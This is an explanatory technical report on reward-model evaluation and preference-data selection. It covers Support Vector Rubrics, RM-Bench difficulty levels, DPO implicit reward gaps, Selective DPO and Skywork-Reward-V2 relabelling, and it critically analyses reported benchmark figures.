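2. For each criterion, a judge marks both responses as pass or fail and says which is better. The difference in pass marks contributes −1, 0 or 1, and the preference adds or subtracts 0.25. Call the result zᵢ, which is positive if criterion i favours the first response.
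3. A small neural network reads the words of the prompt and gives each criterion a relevance αᵢ(x), which is zero for most of them. Each criterion also has a general weight wᵢ that is the same for every prompt.
4. Training adjusts the relevances and weights so that the chosen response wins by a clear margin.

The margin between responses a and b is

$$F(x,a,b) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i(x,a,b)$$

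and the main part of the loss is log(1 + e^(−F)), which is the Bradley-Terry loss from the first section with F in place of the reward gap.

The blockchain pair discussed earlier can serve as an example, with invented weights. Response A suits the grandparents and response B is full of jargon:

| Criterion | z | Combined weight, first version | Combined weight, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lay reader can follow it | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
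| It explains the mechanism precisely | −0.25 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| It has three sentences | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Margin in favour of A | | 0.60 | 0.00 |

A wins clearly with the first set of weights, but with the second, the precision criterion cancels out the other two and the margin is zero.

After each round of training, pairs with a margin of 0.2 or less become *support pairs*. The name comes from support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends on the examples closest to it. For each support pair, a language model writes another response that looks plausible but is worse than the chosen one in an important way. The system derives new criteria from these pairs, removes redundant or rarely useful criteria, and trains again. After three rounds, the bank holds 1,024 criteria. For a new prompt, the network selects six of them before the judge receives any response.

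| Evaluator | RubricBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, no rubric | 55.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, own rubric | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4, own rubric | 60.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.4, no rubric | 61.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, no rubric | 63.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, SVR criteria | 82.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, human rubric | 83.1 |

Sun and colleagues write that ordinary methods all score below 62%, but in their own test of other judges, Qwen3.5-397B scored 63.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 64.4% with its own rubrics. SVR still scored far higher than both.

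### What the learned criteria may have learned

One explanation for the result is that the missing criteria can be learned from ordinary preference data. The bank of criteria also helps judges that had no part in building it. With the criteria fixed, four other judges score between 77.4% and 82.4%, and GPT-4o-mini rises from 56.1% to 80.3%. Accuracy fell to 73.5% when the language model described good responses in general instead of comparing the chosen response with the rejected one, and to 77.6% when the selection of support pairs was left out.

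The other explanation is that the training data, HelpSteer3, resembles part of the test, because it is also one of RubricBench's sources. Sun and colleagues removed the 4.86% of training pairs that shared a run of 13 words or word-like units with a test benchmark. This should catch most copied text, but it can miss reworded prompts and short ones, such as the nine-word savings question. Even without any copied text, the remaining pairs come from the same annotation project as part of the test, so the bank could reflect those annotators' preferences, including ones that other users don't share. Of the bank's 159 coding criteria, 118 are about format, such as whether the code sits in a properly marked block.

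Some results fit poorly with the idea that SVR supplies the particular criteria each prompt needs. The judge scores 81.5% with only the top-ranked criterion, 64.3% with six equally weighted criteria, and 82.8% with six criteria and learned weights. Nearly all of the accuracy therefore comes from one criterion per prompt, while the human rubrics usually have four to six items and work better with more of them.

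That criterion is seldom specific to the subject. STEM and coding pairs make up nearly half of RubricBench, and SVR gets 82.4% and 83.4% of them right, respectively. But only two of the 45,693 recorded selections were of STEM criteria, and 32 were of coding criteria. (The count must include more than the final six criteria for each of the 1,147 pairs, which would total only 6,882.) SVR seems to rely mostly on general criteria about accuracy or avoiding misinformation. Perhaps GPT-OSS-120B could already find the errors and only needed a prompt to weigh them. If so, a one-line instruction might achieve much of what the bank does, which would be easy to test.

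SVR also succeeds on different pairs from the human rubrics:

| | Human rubric right | Human rubric wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SVR right | 798 | 152 |
| SVR wrong | 155 | 42 |

If SVR and the human rubrics made their mistakes independently, we would expect both to fail on about 33 pairs, close to the actual 42. They would fail together much more often if SVR had recovered the criteria that people write. In one case, a user wanted a self-introduction polished, and SVR chose a tidy list of suggestions over the revised text because the bank had no criterion for whether the response did the task. In another, the human rubric gave a long email credit for completeness, while SVR correctly chose the brief one the user had asked for.

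The pattern of disagreements gives some evidence against the second explanation. If familiarity with HelpSteer3 were the main cause, SVR's advantage over the human rubrics should be largest on pairs from that dataset. Judging by the paper's group names, SVR instead appears to do better on pairs from PPE, with a net lead of seven pairs in the human-preference group and five in a programming group. In the groups named after parts of HelpSteer3, it leads by four on general prompts but trails by ten on code and one on STEM.

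The learned criteria help much less on average on other benchmarks. Adding them to GPT-OSS-120B raised its average over RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench only from 87.0% to 87.2%. Sun and colleagues say that these benchmarks leave little room for improvement, which is true of some parts. But on RewardBench 2, instruction following rose from 67.5% to 81.9% while safety fell from 83.3% to 72.4%. Because the criteria raise scores on some kinds of comparison and lower them on others, the 27.6-point gain on RubricBench does little to predict the gain on other benchmarks.

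SVR shows that judges can reach human-rubric accuracy on RubricBench without human rubrics. The evidence that SVR has learned generally useful criteria is weaker. Breaking down accuracy on RubricBench pairs by source would help settle the question, as would testing a bank trained on data unrelated to any of the sources.

The more recent *Rubricon*, which presents a method for generating rubrics without preference labels, reports 59.8% accuracy on the same benchmark. This figure counts only comparisons in which the two responses' rubric scores differ by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves 1,760 of 3,441 comparisons (each pair is counted three times). If the rest were decided by coin flips, accuracy would be about 55%. The OpenRubrics method, with 57.5% on 2,133 comparisons, would also reach about 55%, so Rubricon's apparent lead comes partly from excluding more comparisons.

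### RM-Bench by difficulty

In the original RM-Bench results, the best model was right in 46.6% of hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Sun and colleagues report much higher accuracy for newer evaluators. The last column repeats their RubricBench scores.

| Evaluator | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | RubricBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3 | 95.4 | 84.9 | 61.0 |
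| GPT-OSS-120B, SVR criteria | 96.2 | 94.6 | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, no rubric | 93.9 | 91.1 | 81.8 | 55.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, own rubric | 79.2 | 72.5 | 68.1 | 59.0 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 82.6 | 72.9 | 55.4 | 46.0 |

Compared with the 2024 leader, Skywork-Reward-V2 gains about 21 points on normal comparisons and 38 on hard ones, and loses nothing on easy ones. It therefore detects errors better and depends less on style. If it had overcorrected by preferring plain answers, its easy score would have fallen. Normal comparisons are now nearly saturated, but hard ones still leave some room for improvement.

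The same model is right on only 61% of RubricBench pairs, and it came last of ten in Luo and colleagues' competition between reward models. RM-Bench tests whether an evaluator notices an error despite the style of the answer. RubricBench also includes unstated requirements and the preferences of particular annotators, and a model can be good at noticing errors without being good at judging these.

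Self-generated rubrics lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by 14 to 19 points at every level of RM-Bench but raised its score on RubricBench by four points. A team that tested its rubric generator only on RubricBench would miss the drop on RM-Bench.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, describe a judge that lists how two responses differ and decides which differences matter before writing criteria. Their 8-billion-parameter version scores 76.1% on RM-Bench overall, and they say it surpasses all open-source reward models. Their comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, which averages 92.5% across the three scores given above.

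The training experiments are more informative. When the judge was rewarded only for correct verdicts, its RewardBench score rose from 84.2% to 85.4%, but its RM-Bench score fell from 73.5% to 71.8%. The share of correct verdicts that didn't rest on the reference reasons rose from 11.5% to 21.6%. The judge had learned shortcuts that worked on the easier benchmark and failed more often on the harder one. Pairwise accuracy can't reveal such shortcuts directly, because a correct verdict counts the same whatever the reason for it.

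### Do better scores lead to better models?

A reward model is useful if it helps to train a better language model or choose a better response, so researchers also compare benchmark scores with those outcomes. In the RM-Bench paper, scores on the benchmark correlated more strongly with the performance of trained policies than RewardBench scores did. For PPE, researchers used different reward models to train copies of one language model, then let visitors to a public website vote on the copies' answers. Accuracy on PPE's pairs helped to predict the votes. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with best-of-N results but are a less dependable guide to reinforcement learning, where it also matters whether the reward model and the policy come from the same base model.

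Chen and colleagues' results allow a similar small comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a policy using preference pairs instead of reinforcement learning against a reward. Different reward models supplied the preferences. The last column averages the resulting policy's win rate on Arena-Hard with two versions of its win rate on AlpacaEval. Before training, the average was 40.3.

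| Reward model | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4 | 67.7 | 42.2 |
| RubricRM | 82.7 | 70.0 | 47.1 |
| RIGHTDIFF, 4B | 84.8 | 74.1 | 47.1 |
| RIGHTDIFF, 8B | 86.1 | 76.1 | 48.7 |

Of the four reward models, ArmoRM has the highest RewardBench score but produced the weakest policy. RM-Bench ranks the four in the same order as the policies they produced, apart from a tie. Four models are too few to establish a correlation, and two of them came from the team that ran the test, but the example shows that a high score on mostly easy pairs can be misleading.

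*Rubrics on Trial* runs a more controlled test, in which one fixed model checks responses against rubrics from five methods, so only the rubrics differ. The paper measures pairwise accuracy on nine sets of mostly hard pairs from JudgeBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench's Chat Hard section. Each method then generates new rubrics for WildChat prompts, and these rubrics provide the reward for training three policies with reinforcement learning. The policy columns show Arena-Hard scores corrected for style.

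| Rubric method | Nine sets, average (%) | Chat Hard alone (%) | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 27.6 | 53.4 | 72.2 |
| Direct generation | 71.1 | 73.3 | 29.5 | 55.2 | 73.6 |
| TICK | 71.6 | 72.8 | 29.6 | 55.5 | 72.4 |
| RocketEval | 73.3 | 71.9 | 30.9 | 56.1 | 72.8 |
| ChaseTail | 76.0 | 72.0 | 31.9 | 55.8 | 73.7 |
| The paper's own method | 79.2 | 77.0 | 33.1 | 57.9 | 74.8 |

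Averaging over several hard sets seems to predict policy scores much better than using Chat Hard alone. The rank correlation between the nine-set average and the policy scores is 1.0 for the first policy, 0.9 for the second and 0.7 for the third, compared with 0.1, 0.0 and 0.5 for Chat Hard. Direct generation scores higher than ChaseTail on Chat Hard, but ChaseTail's rubrics produced the better policy each time. The two methods are only 1.2 points apart on Chat Hard, or about five pairs, so the problem may be the size of the set more than its content.

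The correlations probably overstate how well this would work for unrelated reward models. Real reward models differ in base model and training data as well as criteria. GPT-4.1 also scored the policies, and a smaller version of it had checked the rubrics during training, so any bias the two share would help the same methods at both stages.

Hard pairs can also miss differences that matter in training. On RubricBench, *Rubricon* is only 1.1 points ahead of RRD, a competing rubric generator, and each figure has a standard error of nearly two points. A language model trained on health questions with *Rubricon*'s rubrics scored 0.739 against physicians' criteria, while one trained with RRD's scored 0.708. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 0.021 to 0.043, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. RubricBench has no separate health section, and a general benchmark may be a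 poor guide to a specialised use.

Best-of-N raises another difficulty because it depends only on which response scores highest. Suppose two reward models each rank 16 responses to a prompt, which form 120 pairs. The first ranks everything correctly except that it puts the worst response on top. The second always puts the best response on top but orders the other 15 at random.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Pairwise accuracy (%) | Response selected |
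|---|---|---|---|
| First | 105 | 87.5 | the worst |
| Second | 67.5 on average | 56.3 | the best |

The first model has far higher pairwise accuracy but is useless for best-of-16. The example is extreme, but a reward model that overrates one kind of response, such as confident nonsense, will tend to pick that kind more often as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain one. RMGAP's results show a mild version of this problem in real evaluators, since the most accurate model on pairs isn't the one that most often picks the best of four responses.

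The example also suggests why hard pairs could be more relevant to best-of-N than random ones. The first model's 15 mistakes all involve one bad response that it scores too highly, and a benchmark built to include such responses would expose this fault. The model would judge most pairs in a random sample correctly.

Yue and colleagues tested best-of-8 directly. They wrote a reusable judging guide for each type of task. The guides raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 12 to 19 points for their three main judges. A language model then produced eight responses to each prompt, and each judge picked the best one with and without the guide. When the picks differed, a stronger model compared them. The guided picks generally won more often, but the advantage was weaker for some judges and types of task. Yue and colleagues think this is partly because eight responses from the same model often differ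 very little in substance, and partly because the stronger model's preferences didn't always match the guide's criteria.

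## Hard pairs in training data

A pair that is good for testing reward models isn't always good for training one, even one that fails on hard pairs. A benchmark can include pairs that most models get wrong, because its purpose is to separate good evaluators from weak ones, but a training pair has to teach the model something that also helps on other prompts. Suppose that two proofs differ in a single invalid step, which only the strongest models detect. The pair is useful in a benchmark because it identifies those models. If a small reward model that can't detect the step is trained on the same pair, training still pushes it to score the sound proof higher, and it may learn to do so from something incidental, such as the proof's length.

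Wrong labels also do more harm in training than in testing. One wrong label in a test of 1,000 pairs changes a score by a tenth of a point. In training, a wrong label pushes the model toward the worse response, most strongly when the model clearly preferred the better one.

### The reward inside a DPO model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It compares the policy with a frozen copy from before training, called the reference model, and measures how much more or less likely each response has become. Write π_θ(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the reference model's probability. The *implicit reward* is

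$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where β is a constant that the developer sets. The reward gap for a pair is

$$\Delta = \hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r)$$

and the loss is −log σ(Δ), the Bradley-Terry loss from the first section with implicit rewards in place of a reward model's scores.

In an invented example, β is 0.1. The log-probability of the chosen response is −80 under the reference model and −77 under the policy, a rise of 3, so its reward is 0.3. The rejected response has gone from −75 to −73, so its reward is 0.2 and the gap is 0.1. The rejected response is still the more likely of the two, but the reward counts only the change since training began. The table adds two more pairs, one with a large gap and one with a negative gap:

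| Pair | Change in log-probability, chosen | Change in log-probability, rejected | Gap Δ | Loss | Weight σ(−Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +12 | −18 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | +3 | +2 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 3 | −10 | +10 | −2.0 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

The weight in the last column comes from differentiating the loss and scales how strongly each pair changes the policy. Other things being equal, pair 2 has about ten times the effect of pair 1, and pair 3 nearly nineteen times. Training on pair 3 corrects a serious mistake if its label is right, but undoes something the policy had learned correctly if the label is wrong.

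### Keeping the pairs with the smallest gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, argue that models learn the most from pairs with a small implicit reward gap because these pairs have large weights. They compute every pair's gap with an existing DPO model and its reference model, and keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest gaps. The selected pairs can be used to train a different model.

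They tested the method on four datasets. SHP has human preferences, and the other three have automatic labels. For each dataset, they trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model and tested it on RewardBench. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and used AlpacaEval 2 to measure how often a judge preferred its answers to a fixed competitor's. The win rates below are corrected for answer length.

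| Dataset | Pairs | RewardBench: smallest gaps, 10% | RewardBench: random 10% | RewardBench: all pairs | Win rate: smallest gaps, 10% | Win rate: random 10% | Win rate: all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
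| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The selected pairs beat a random sample of the same size every time, but for reward models they beat the full dataset overall only on SHP. Qi and colleagues say that their method surpasses the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases, but it is ahead in 11 of their 20 RewardBench results, counting each section and the total.

Accuracy on the Reasoning section fell with all four datasets, including a drop from 83.5% to 61.4% with Skywork. Accuracy on Chat Hard rose with three of the four, including an increase from 68.9% to 77.9% with Skywork. Small-gap pairs seem to help a reward model judge close answers and deliberate traps, but they seem to lack much of what it needs to judge mathematics and code.

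The policy results look better. Counting results with and without the length correction, the selected pairs beat the full dataset in seven of eight comparisons. But a random 10% of the data also beat it in four of the eight, so some of the gain probably comes from training on less data. The selected pairs beat the random sample in all eight comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. No single result is convincing, because a win rate near 18% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

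The argument for small gaps also doesn't quite fit the method, because it assumes that gaps are zero or above. Qi and colleagues call negative gaps undesirable, but they sort by the signed value, so pairs with large negative gaps, such as pair 3, come first. If the DPO model ranks at least 10% of the pairs opposite to their labels, every selected pair will be one of these. That much disagreement is very likely on SHP, because reward models rarely match more than about 70% of human preference labels. The method then amounts to adversarial filtering with a single model, which concentrates wrong labels, as calculated earlier in the report.

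An experiment with different shares of SHP supports the same conclusion. The reward model scored 62.8% when trained on the 5% of pairs with the lowest gaps, 70.6% with the lowest 10%, and 71.1% with the lowest 15%. The 5% sample was probably large enough, since it contains about 19,000 pairs, more than twice as many as the 10% samples from Skywork or UltraFeedback. More likely, many of the pairs with the most negative gaps have wrong or arbitrary labels, and adding the next 5% diluted them. Training on a random 5% of SHP would help test this explanation.

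### Leaving out the hardest pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, give nearly the opposite advice. They argue that pairs beyond a model's capacity make it worse even when the labels are right. Their method, Selective DPO, finds and removes these pairs as follows:

1. Split the dataset into random halves and train one DPO model on each half.
2. Have each model compute the loss on the half it hasn't seen.
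3. Repeat with two more random splits and average each pair's three losses.
4. Keep the pairs with the lowest average loss, and train a fresh copy of the policy on them from easiest to hardest.

The order of difficulty is fairly stable. Gao and colleagues trained four models ten times each on different samples of the data and recorded when each of 300 test pairs reached a gap above 0.4 and stayed there. Pairs that one model learned late tended to be learned late by the others too. The average loss on unseen pairs, which takes much less compute to measure, gave almost the same order.

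Keeping only the easiest half of UltraFeedback's preference pairs raised a Mistral 7B policy's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 12.5% to 28.9%, and a Llama 3 8B policy's from 15.5% to 25.3%. Correcting for length reduces the gains to 12.0 and 6.7 points, because the method favours longer responses. The gains may also be slightly overstated, since the team chose the 50% share after earlier tests on the same prompts, though with a different evaluator. The order of the easy pairs seems to matter little, since they worked about as well when shuffled.

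Larger models could use more of the hard pairs. In tests with a smaller dataset and Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, the best share of the data to train on was about 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion. This is the clearest evidence that difficulty depends on the model as well as on the quality of the data.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the hard pairs were mislabelled. They reversed the labels of the hardest 40%, found no improvement, and concluded that wrong labels weren't the main cause. But that test would detect the problem only if most of those labels were wrong. Suppose 120 of 400 hard pairs have the wrong label. Reversing all 400 fixes those 120 and spoils the other 280, so the number of wrong labels more than doubles. Reversing only the labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores raised the win rates by less than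 a point. That is better evidence for their conclusion, although it depends on how accurate those scores are.

The paper's examples suggest that the hard pairs include both demanding tasks and labelling errors. Around the 60th percentile of difficulty, the labels are correct but the tasks are demanding, such as adding large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. The paper describes two of the three hardest pairs as mislabelled. One prompt asks only for punctuation in a short phrase. The rejected response adds it, while the chosen one continues with an unwanted essay about the Alaskan coast.

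Selective DPO, which leaves out hard pairs, gave all four policies lower scores than ordinary DPO on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Mistral dropped from 30.4% to 14.5%, partly because it gave some correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised its score to 28.6%, so the discarded pairs evidently included some that it needed.

### Whether the two results conflict

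The two papers measure difficulty in almost the same way. Gao and colleagues use the loss −log σ(Δ), which rises as the gap falls. The measures differ mainly in which model computes the gap. Gao and colleagues use copies of the policy they intend to train, while Qi and colleagues use an unrelated DPO model and find that changing it makes little difference. However, if each team could keep only one pair from the worked example, Qi and colleagues would keep pair 3, and Gao and colleagues would keep pair 1.

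Both teams beat the full UltraFeedback dataset on plain win rate, one with hard pairs and the other with easy ones. These results are compatible because the full dataset is easy to beat on that measure. Even a random 10% of it did so in Qi and colleagues' experiment.

Qi and colleagues compared their method with Selective DPO and got better results on all four datasets. But they limited every method to 10% of the data, so they tested Selective DPO with only the easiest tenth. Gao and colleagues recommend using about half and warn that very small shares leave only the simplest pairs. Qi and colleagues also describe Selective DPO as using a reward model's uncertainty, which isn't part of the original method.

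The papers disagree about the hardest tenth of a dataset, which one would keep and the other would discard first. Neither trains the same policy on both selections, so their results don't show which is better. Part of the disagreement may come from labels, because the gap alone doesn't show whether a pair is subtle or mislabelled. Pairs with small positive gaps seem safer than pairs with large negative ones, at least until someone has checked the labels. Support Vector Rubrics also benefits from pairs near the boundary.

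### Mixing weak and strong preferences

ToolRM's training data includes pairs with a range of score gaps, not just small or just large ones. Li and colleagues gave each tool-use task to five language models and compared their tool calls with a reference answer. A response scores zero if it makes the wrong number of calls or repeats one. Otherwise, its score is the share of arguments it got right in each reference call, averaged over the calls.

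In the earlier travel request, the correct response searches for flights with three arguments and books a hotel with four. A response that gets only the number of nights wrong scores (1 + 3/4)/2 = 0.875, and one that omits the hotel booking scores 0. Pairing each with a fully correct response gives score differences of 0.125 and 1. Li and colleagues call this difference the *preference intensity*, and they balance the training set to include weak, moderate and strong preferences.

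They also discard any task that none of the five models solved, because they suspect an error in the task or its reference answer. VL-RewardBench kept the pairs that its whole panel failed, but people then checked them all. A training set of 30,000 pairs would need far more checking, so discarding these tasks is a reasonable precaution, even though it also removes some that were valid but hard.

| Training data for the 4-billion-parameter judge | Accuracy (%) |
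|---|---|
| None | 57.6 |
| 30,000 pairs chosen at random | 67.2 |
| 30,000 pairs chosen with balancing | 71.9 |

About two thirds of the gain therefore comes from training on any such pairs, and the other third comes from the selection method. The random version dropped the balance of sources, the balance of weak and strong preferences, and the priority for complex tasks all at once, so the experiment can't show how much the balance of preference strengths contributed. In a separate test, 30,000 pairs worked better than 40,000, which Li and colleagues attribute to the simpler tasks in the larger set.

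### Relabelling disputed pairs

For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues used the reward model's mistakes to decide which labels to check. They worked in eight rounds. In each one, they tested the current reward model on pairs that people had labelled carefully, then searched a large pool of unchecked pairs for similar ones. If p is the probability that the reward model gives to the human-preferred response, the number of similar pairs to retrieve is

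$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A pair that the model gets wrong brings in eight others, a pair with p = 0.6 brings in four, and a pair with p = 0.95 brings in one. Several language models then relabel the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as a guide.

In the second stage, the team applied the reward model to tens of millions of pairs from public datasets. A pair could keep its label if the label matched the reward model's preference, and language models judged the other pairs again. The team also checked pairs with a second reward model trained only on human-checked labels. They first discarded the pairs that failed these checks, then tried reversing their labels and adding them back.

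The table shows average benchmark scores for reward models trained on the data from all eight rounds:

| How the team checked the labels | Doubtful pairs left out | Doubtful pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Language models and a reward model, without human guidance | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Human labels, and language models guided by them | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Training on the original labels gave a score of 72.2. Reversing the preference in doubtful pairs added four points when human labels guided the checks, but almost nothing without them. In a separate experiment, human labels raised the score by 0.4 points when annotators had only the conversation and two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had a description of what the user wanted, a search engine and other tools.

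Liu and colleagues then asked people to judge samples of the retained and reversed pairs from the second stage. People agreed with 86% of the retained labels and 92% of the reversals. When an older Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters did the filtering, people agreed with only 57% of the reversals. This matches the earlier calculation, in which a label is more often wrong when a better judge disagrees with it. It also suggests that keeping disputed pairs with their original labels is risky, at least for machine-labelled data like most of this pool. The DPO model that Qi and colleagues used may have been a weaker judge. If so, more of its disagreements with the labels would have been its own mistakes, and those pairs would have been worth training on.

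The experiments show that better labels help, but not whether pairs found by searching near the reward model's mistakes improved the model more than random pairs would have. The test of individual steps can't settle this because it used a random sample of unchecked pairs.

### Training against surface bias

The Skywork-Reward-V2 models also show how size affects what a reward model learns from the same data. All the models below trained on the same 26 million pairs, and the columns give their RM-Bench accuracy:

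| Qwen3 version, parameters | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 93.0 | 83.4 | 59.7 |
| 4 billion | 92.1 | 84.7 | 67.9 |
| 8 billion | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |

Hard accuracy rises by 15 points from the smallest model to the largest, while easy accuracy changes little. The larger models therefore depend less on style and haven't just switched to preferring plain answers. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models can learn from harder pairs, although larger models may also start out better at detecting errors.

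Changing the mix of training pairs can produce a less useful improvement. Wang and colleagues' reweighting, for example, raised hard accuracy but lowered easy accuracy. A training set in which the plainer response usually wins could have a similar effect, because a model could fit most of the labels by preferring plain responses. Including pairs in which the more elaborate response is better would make that shortcut less reliable, as it does in a benchmark.
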